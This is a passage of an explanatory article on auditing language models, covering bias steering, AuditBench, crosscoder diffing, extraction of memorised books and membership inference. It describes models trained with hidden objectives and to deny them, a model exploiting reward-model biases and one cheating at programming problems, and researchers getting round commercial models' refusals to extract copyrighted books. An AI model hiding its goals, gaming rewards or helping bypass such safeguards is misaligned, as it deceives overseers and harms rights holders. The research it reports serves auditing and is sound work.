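For Llama 3.1, credit history had an index of 0.33 without steering and 0.34 with it. Steering shifted the indices of the most influential variables by no more than 0.01 in any model, whereas adding names shifted some by up to 0.07.

The second check covers only facts listed in the application, so it can't rule out a hidden trait such as "caring". The race vector is even more doubtful. The researchers built one version from the two dialects, partly using tweets, so it could also represent informal writing. They also noticed that the models associated many sentences with a different group than the labeled one.

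Steering might also create activations that no real application would produce. To limit this, the researchers scaled each vector so that values of λ between −1 and 1 cover the range of leanings in their second set of texts. They acknowledge that those texts may not resemble the inputs in a real audit. The method also assumes that a single direction can represent gender, which may be too simple, since some concepts seem to need several directions.

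Given these doubts, a high sensitivity score is best treated as a lead, to be followed up by looking for realistic inputs that produce the same effect. In the credit task, the names produced the same effect, but nothing comparable supports the 19.7 points in the court task.

### Removing race and gender from a hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks used similar vectors to reduce the hiring gaps that appeared when they added realistic details to the prompts. The gaps reached 12 points and favoured both women and Black candidates. They first guessed that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those phrases.

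They then edited the activations. For each layer, they averaged a model's activations over made-up scenarios about members of one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference to find a direction u. Whenever the model read a CV, they moved its activations v to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the average position along u is 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for the other, the midpoint b is 0.5. Every applicant ends up at 0.5, so the model can no longer distinguish the groups along that direction.

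A simpler edit would set every applicant's value to zero, but zero may be far from the normal values for either group. Zeroing worked for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the values to the midpoint between the two groups avoided this problem.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, including Mistral's, which had been 11 points. It hardly affected Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but lowered Gemma 3 27B's by 1.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

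The edit also helped to explain why models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges, which output tests had left unclear. Karvonen and Marks had extracted the race direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, yet editing it still removed most of the gap. This makes race the more likely explanation, although the direction could also represent related concepts.

### Audits with a known answer

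Nobody has a complete list of the biases in a real model, so researchers can't easily tell which auditing method finds the most. They get around this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking others to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know this investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Those three had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. The result suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

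AuditBench gives a clearer comparison, because none of its tools uses the training data. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some are biases in the ordinary sense, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per investigation.

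| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus getting the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a second AI model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent sees all the results. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

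White-box tools helped with some models. The team had taught half the models their behaviour through documents describing it, and the other half through example conversations. For document-taught models that had received the milder of two types of training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had received the tougher type, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points on average, whether the models had learned from documents or conversations.

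Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't exhibit, and the agent wasted time investigating it. The "honesty" vector apparently made models more likely to confess, whether or not the confession was true. An auditor who took such a confession as proof of bias could wrongly conclude that a model was biased.

Two cases show how much the best tool depends on the behaviour. One model was unusually sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in only one of 16 attempts using chat. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder, because the active features concerned regulation and criticism of governments. But two of the black-box tools led to success 15 times. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When that model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked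 at Anthropic, and the agent then found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

These results understate the value of having the weights, which can help even an auditor who never looks at activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of the model's reply or make the model write the user's messages, and ordinary chat services don't usually let customers do either.

The results also depend on the agent. In a model that cheated at programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models, and a stronger agent might use such clues better. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges from ordinary training.

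### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied a bias that is easy to overlook because each answer may look harmless by itself. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to give advice that assumes the user is, for example, a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. A small AI auditor then had to guess which gender the model assumed. Writing the start of the model's reply was among the most effective techniques, while reading the model's activations also helped, but less.

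This auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two methods without such a hint. Each method compared a model that had the same kind of hidden assumption with the original model, using their answers to 1,000 real prompts. One used a language model to describe the differences, and the other passed the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. Both detected that the altered model wrote shorter and poorer answers, but neither detected the assumption about gender.

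Kempf and colleagues later checked the model's answers and found that none contained the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the bias, though they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have revealed it, but an auditor would have needed to suspect a gender bias to write them.

### Comparing the features of two models

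*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents a method of searching for unsuspected biases. A sparse autoencoder catalogues the features of one model, while a crosscoder catalogues those of two models together. The paper's version divides the catalogue into three parts: features shared by both models, features reserved for the first, and features reserved for the second. It must reconstruct each model's activations from only the shared features and those reserved for that model. A reserved feature may represent something that only one of the models has.

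One study compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. One of the features reserved for Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it produce something like propaganda, and turning it down made it answer more truthfully. A similar change to Llama had almost no effect. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and turning it up changed a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

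Qwen's feature helps to explain a refusal that users encounter. Llama's normal answer was balanced, so its feature shows only that someone could push the model towards a pro-American slant. An auditor who counted both features as political bias would repeat the mistake that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with word embeddings.

The method also isn't fully reliable. Over five training runs with different settings or random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the catalogue to form hypotheses, then testing each one by steering the model and by examining its outputs.

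They had also expected to find the political features, because of earlier research. A better example of a surprise is a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When the feature was turned up, the model refused, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down made the model try to recite protected works, but it mostly made up the words.

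Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say where any of these features came from. A developer could have trained Qwen to follow the party's line, or Qwen could have learned to do so from text that already did. Turning the feature up or down has the same effect either way, so this experiment can't show which happened.

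## How much of the training text can be recovered from a model?

Some models can reproduce a novel almost word for word, even though a file of weights, unlike a compiled program, contains no readable text to search. A model running offline can't look the text up, so training must have encoded it in the weights. How much researchers can recover depends heavily on the text. One open-weight model holds nearly all of the first Harry Potter book but very little of most other books researchers have tested it on.

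### From token probabilities to passages

In the usual test, an auditor takes 100 tokens from a document, gives the model the first 50, and compares its continuation with the other 50. Extraction is verbatim if the model, always picking its most probable token, reproduces those 50 exactly. Near-verbatim extraction allows small differences, such as a missing comma. It suits long passages, where a single error would otherwise disqualify thousands of correct words.

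Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the exact passage when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The chance for a 50-token passage is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. If every token has a probability of 0.99, p is about 0.61. If every token has a probability of 0.9, p is about 0.005, or one in 200. So even a model that gives each correct token a fairly high probability will rarely reproduce a whole passage, and a high p is hard to explain unless the model has memorised the text.

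Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how the simple yes-or-no test can miss memorised text. In their example, a model called Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so when the model always took its first choice, it went wrong there and never recovered. When it drew tokens at random instead, it had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n tries is

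1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which reaches about 90% after 13 tries.

An auditor with the weights can calculate p, the probability that the model produces the passage in one try, without sampling. Running the model once over the whole passage gives the probability of each of its 50 tokens, and multiplying these gives p, even if it is one in a billion. An auditor who sees only outputs has to sample repeatedly. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 tries give only a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once, and estimating p accurately takes many more.

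With or without the weights, the auditor needs a copy of the passage to compare with. Without one, the auditor can have the model continue a prompt, but can't tell which of the many plausible continuations is genuine. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, found that membership inference scores barely helped to pick the right one on a small, older model. Tests that rely on a copy can confirm a suspicion about a particular book, but they can't produce a list of everything the model has memorised.

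### Why the whole corpus can't fit

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048 (2^11) possibilities, so recording one takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording that token with the model's help takes only 1 bit, so the model has memorised the other 10. The team added up the memorised bits over all the training data and repeated this with larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

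At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is some 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times as much as the model can hold. Morris and colleagues put the same corpus at around 7 terabytes, which is still more than 1,900 times the model's capacity. The model has about one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

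The figure of 3.6 bits comes from models with no more than about 20 million parameters, and other experiments give lower ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. Whichever figure is right, eight billion weights stored at 16 bits each make a 16-gigabyte file, which can't hold more than 16 gigabytes of information. So nobody will ever recover such a model's whole corpus by running it backwards, as one commenter under Schneier's post expected someone would.

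That is still enough space for many individual works. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 0.27 megabytes, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 13,000 novels of that length without compression.

Which texts a model memorises depends partly on how often they occur. Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with the duplicates removed. The models memorised individual texts until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns instead. With enough training data, they completed passages from it hardly more often than passages outside it. Repeated text is more likely to be memorised because every copy pushes the weights in the same direction, and a famous novel can appear in a corpus many times, as full copies and as quotations.

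### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, are known to have trained on. They chose half of the 200 at random and picked the rest themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

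For each book, they took the first 100 tokens, used 50 as the prompt and calculated p for the other 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 tests. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted passage.

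The table gives the coverage of two books at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p at least 1% | The same, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% | The same, p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
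| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. At the basic threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96% of the Harry Potter book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 2% of most of the 200 books. An average would hide this contrast, since the model completes only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

To check that they weren't counting text the model could produce by chance, the researchers ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold. The threshold is therefore very conservative, and the reported coverage probably understates how much text the model memorised.

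Coverage also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A model's size is a poor predictor of how much of a particular book it has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B covered 6% and DeepSeek's 67B model covered 4%.

The coverage test takes its prompts from the book itself, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could extract it. For the Harry Potter book, however, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1 and differences mostly in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

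### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They didn't have token probabilities, so they compared the models' output with the books. To rule out coincidences, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered.

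| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the researchers' requests, but the researchers had to get round the other two models' safeguards. They used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking of how much each model has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than its weights.

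Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts, on 13 books in all, recovered less than 10%. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced was about 3,700 words. As a check, the team also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, and none of the models could continue it.

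All four models are now old, and newer ones may have better safeguards. But even if a safeguard stops a model from reciting a book, the book may still be in the weights.

### Text that chat training hides

Fine-tuning can restore recall that chat training has suppressed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, then tested them on books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced single passages of more than 460 words and, in the paper's main result, up to 85–90% of a book.

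Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the long passages are genuine but rejects the headline figure of 85–90%. That figure counts every run of five or more words that also occurs in the book, even one like "two cups on the table", and pools the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can easily be coincidences. The prompts also contained a detailed summary of each excerpt, so a model could sometimes rebuild a short phrase from names and events in the summary. Cooper says the researchers should have measured how much such matches inflated the result by running the same test on books published after the models were trained.

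Cooper co-wrote both of the book studies above and so has a stake in how the field measures extraction, but figures in the current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* largely support the first objection. When the fine-tuning books and the test book had different authors, average coverage was 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words made up about 77% of that coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%, or roughly 3% of the average book. When books were compared with text that the models had written for unrelated books, average coverage was still 11%, even though there was nothing to recall.

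Leaks from the prompts are unlikely to explain the long passages, because the overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. But the paper includes no test on books published after training, so it only partly answers the second objection.

Even by the stricter standard, fine-tuning can recover large parts of a few books. Runs of more than 50 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o cover 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. For a typical book, however, the headline figure greatly overstates how much fine-tuning recovers.

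The same paper reports results for both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published. The base model reached a coverage of 92% and reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words. The chat version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, not far above what coincidence produces, but fine-tuning raised it to between 50% and 80%. These figures use the disputed measure, so their exact size means little, but changes this large suggest that chat training had hidden the text without removing it. Where a developer publishes the base model, an auditor should test that version too.

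### What a recital proves

If a model reproduces a long passage, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the passage or something very close to it, but it doesn't identify the document the passage came from. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could complete four short stretches of the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Coates quotes both, and both appear all over the web.

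Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to rule out the web as the source of their passages. They searched two collections of web text, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, and found no exact match for about 90% of passages longer than 150 words. Since 80 of their 81 test books are in well-known pirate collections, they suspect that the developers used pirated copies. But when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the longest passages still had no match. Most of the longest passages are therefore on the web in a slightly different form, which weakens the evidence for pirated copies.

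Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can even complete text that its developer has deleted from the training corpus.

1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.
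3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the corpus.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. With a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, they still completed about 1%. The team searched the original corpus for a random sample of the sequences that the models could still complete. They found near-duplicates of every one, which the filters had missed because of small differences. Other sequences that the models completed were easy to predict, such as a list that counts upwards in Roman numerals.

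These targets were only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum, so they were easier to complete by chance or by following a pattern. Many memorised sequences are also of little interest to an auditor. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of the open model OLMo 2 and found that software licences and other standard wording were prominent among the memorised sequences.

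Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also took recent texts that their models could not have seen and created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, with random tokens inserted or the capitalization scrambled. After fine-tuning on only the garbled versions, some models could recite the originals. So a developer could truthfully say that a passage appears nowhere in the corpus, even though the model can produce it word for word. An auditor should ask how the developer searched and whether the search would have caught altered copies.

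A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. The prompt may have been too short, as with *Beloved*, or the model may have refused, as GPT-4.1 did. The model may also have trained on the text without memorising it, which is normal for text that appears only once in a large corpus. Every Llama model in the book study trained on *Sandman Slim*, but an auditor using only extraction would have found almost no sign of it.

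### What courts have decided

Whether weights contain copies of books, songs or pictures also matters under copyright law. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement.

In November 2025, two European courts differed on whether a model's weights can contain infringing copies of its training data. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that lyrics memorised in the weights can be infringing copies, as can lyrics in the output. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court found no infringement on this point because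 the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained".

The rulings concern different laws and different kinds of model, and the evidence also differed. GEMA could point to lyrics the model had produced. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that the High Court might well have decided otherwise if Getty had shown that the weights retained copies. Both are first-instance rulings, so neither settles the matter, and Ahmed and colleagues report that the Munich ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

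American courts have focused on whether training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. By January 2026, judges had ruled in two cases about language models, brought by authors against Anthropic and Meta. Both judges held that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

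Cooper warns lawyers against treating extraction as proof of lost sales. An extracted copy weighs against fair use on that ground only if someone could use it instead of buying the book. A near-complete Harry Potter might be good enough, but five-word fragments would not be, because putting them in order requires the original book and generating them costs far more than buying it.

The measurements also suggest that whether a model contains copies of its training data is too broad a question for courts to ask. *Sandman Slim*, by Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta, is barely detectable in any of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested. But Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Coates, another plaintiff. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor way to bring such claims, since authors in the same class can have very different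 evidence.

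## Can an auditor tell whether a particular document was used in training?

Extraction can miss a book that a model trained on, as it did with *Sandman Slim*. Membership inference looks for a fainter trace, the slight improvement in a model's ability to predict a text after training on it. If a document occurred only once in the corpus, this trace is usually too faint to support a confident answer. Combining the traces of a dozen or more documents can provide good evidence that a developer used a whole collection, but only if the auditor can compare them with similar documents that the developer did not use.

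### Scores for a single document

Most tests need grey-box access. The simplest score is the loss, which is the average error over the document's T tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

As in probabilistic extraction, p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of successive tokens. A low loss suggests that the document is a member, meaning it was in the training corpus. For example, a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05 has a loss of 1.00.

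Unfortunately, a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. A list of the months has a low loss in any decent model, whichever documents the developer used. Other scores try to correct for this. One divides the total loss by the size of the text after zlib, a common compression program, has shrunk it:

zlib score = −(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / compressed size in bytes

Repetitive text compresses well, so it needs an especially low loss to get a low score. (Some versions use the average loss instead of the total.)

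Another score, Min-K%, ignores the easy tokens:

Min-K% score = average of −log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

K is often 20. The idea is that even an easy text contains a few surprising tokens, such as an unusual surname, and that training on the text makes them less surprising. If K is 25, only the example's last token counts, and the score is 3.00.

The most direct correction uses a second model, called a reference model, that did not train on the document:

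reference score = loss in the reference model − loss in the audited model

If the reference model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.02, its loss is 1.23 and the score is 0.23. The three easy tokens cancel out. With this score, a high value suggests that the document was used in training.

Researchers keep proposing refinements. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty about each next token from the loss on that token. A low loss is then stronger evidence that the text was in the training data when many tokens were plausible. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) does not use probabilities. It has the model guess each next word up to 100 times and measures how close the guesses are in meaning to the real word.

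### Why many tests seem to work

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random document used in training above a random one that was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To calculate it, researchers need some documents they know the developer used and some they know it did not. The easy way to get the second group is to pick documents written after training ended. Yi and Li's benchmark, for example, compares Wikipedia text about events added in 2015 and 2016 with text about events from 2025.

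The two groups then differ in much more than membership. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that later articles mention later events, so anyone can separate the groups by such clues without using the model. A test may therefore get a high AUC by detecting the date. The refinement by Ke and colleagues improved the average AUC by up to 3.5 points, but two of the benchmarks they used, WikiMIA and StackMIA, compare text from before 2017 with text from after 2023.

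Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer benchmark from nine parts of the training data of OLMo 2, one of Ai2's open models. They matched members and non-members on wording and, where they could measure them, on date and quality. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training corpus. As a check, they trained a classifier to separate the two groups by word counts alone, and it did no better than guessing.

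On this benchmark, 15 standard tests had an average AUC of 0.58. The zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest tests, had the best average, 0.68. Tests that learned from labelled examples did no better. When Shi and colleagues picked members at random instead of matching the groups, the AUC of one test shifted by 0.42. The direction of the error was unpredictable. For web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of a simple loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31, so an auditor can't correct for mismatched groups by subtracting a fixed amount.

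GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written for training and testing models, was much easier to detect than the other kinds of text. The five best tests had an average AUC of 0.97 on it for the largest model. Ordinary web pages and forum posts about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text, and the number of copies in the corpus didn't explain the difference either.

### An experiment with a coin flip

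Even with well-matched groups, measuring the size of the trace one document leaves requires a second model, identical except that it never trained on the document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for thousands of documents at once in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, using OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights.

1. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The documents in a pair came from the same source and were similar in length and in how hard the model found them to predict.
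2. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document would go into the training data.
3. They took the copy of the model that Ai2 had saved after 4 trillion tokens of training and repeated the next stage, which uses another 50 billion. They fed in the same data in the same order, except that the chosen documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens.
4. They compared the result with the model that Ai2 itself had produced from this stage. It had trained on the same data apart from the replacements, so it served as the reference model.

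The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The team checked this by searching the earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, then trained the model once on one document from each pair. Training raised the average log probability of that document's tokens by 0.022 more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, far too many to be due to chance.

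However, an auditor with a single document has no such partner and must compare the document's score with those of unrelated documents. The next table shows how well this works with different reference models. For the third column, the team set the threshold so that only 1% of non-members would exceed it. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer used a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

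| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best score of this kind) | 0.566 | 1.6% | not given |
| The published copy from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The ordinary loss, zlib and Min-K% scores, which don't use a reference model, had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.527. These scores mostly measure how predictable a document is, and the matching had removed the difference in predictability between members and non-members. The reference model in the last row is better than any real auditor could expect to have, and the test that uses it still misses more than 96% of members.

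A collection is easier because differences between documents average out. The gap between a document and its partner averages 0.0221, but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) × 0.0309 / 0.0221)² ≈ 12

or 13 in the team's more precise calculation. The 0.84 is the same as in the hiring tests, and the 1.64 replaces their 1.96 because only a gap in one direction would count as evidence.

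The choice of these 13 pairs matters because about 90% of the added text came from arXiv, which made all arXiv papers more predictable, including ones the team had held out. The held-out papers gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Using more papers wouldn't have corrected this error, because they had all become more predictable.

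An auditor can catch more than 3.8% of members by setting a separate threshold for each type of document and adjusting for how much the scores vary from token to token. With both changes, the test caught 31.4% of members using the best reference model. Short, formulaic StackExchange posts were the easiest to detect, and the test caught 52% of them even without the adjustment. With both changes, it caught only 12.5% of full arXiv papers. The AUC for papers rose with length up to about 4,000 tokens, and the remaining text added almost nothing.

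### What a positive result is worth

An AUC of 0.767 gives little indication of whether a test can support an accusation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should instead report what share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as one in a thousand. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard. The reference score in the KTH study caught 0.19% of members when it wrongly flagged one in a thousand non-members.

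As in the search for backdoors, a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations if members are rare. The share of positive results that are right is

r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of candidates that are members, t is the share of members the test catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents and one in ten is a member. At a detection rate of 3.8%, the test catches 38 of the 1,000 members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 others. Only 38 of the 128 positive results are right, or about 30%.

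If half of the candidates are members, the test flags 190 members and 50 others, so about 79% of the documents it flags are members. If only one candidate in 500 is a member, less than 1% of the flagged documents are. The auditor rarely knows the share of members in advance, since that is part of what the audit is meant to find out.

Banaei and colleagues also tried to compile lists of members with no more than 5% of the entries wrong. When they used the reference score with one threshold for all documents, they could not list a single document, even when half of the candidates were members.

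### Copies, fading and chat training

Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. In the KTH study, the trace grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of arXiv papers that occurred once, 14% at two copies, 41% at four and 79% at eight. These figures are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two papers determined the threshold. They still suggest that a test could realistically detect a widely copied article, but usually not a private letter.

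Traces also fade as training continues. Documents added in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. Those added near the end kept 82%, but their peak was lower because the training steps shrink over this stage. The fading of early documents and the lower peak of late ones nearly offset each other, so a document's position made little difference to the final model. That may not hold if a developer changes the step size differently.

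Chat training, which often stops a model from reciting books, did not remove this evidence. After the team put both models through Ai2's full procedure for turning the base model into a chat model, the average effect was 89% of its original size, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

These results come from one small model and a late stage of its training. Larger models memorise more, but they also train on more data, so the results could be better or worse for a document among the first trillion tokens a large model trained on. The team also used only token probabilities, and an auditor with the weights can do more.

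### Training a model to reconstruct a document

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), by Yin, Morris and colleagues, describes ADRA, a test that changes the model's weights. Its premise is that a model may hold traces of a document that don't appear in its ordinary outputs, and that suitable further training can bring them out.

1. Split each candidate document into a beginning and an ending. For most ordinary texts, the beginning is about half.
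2. Give the model the beginning and have it write 32 different endings.
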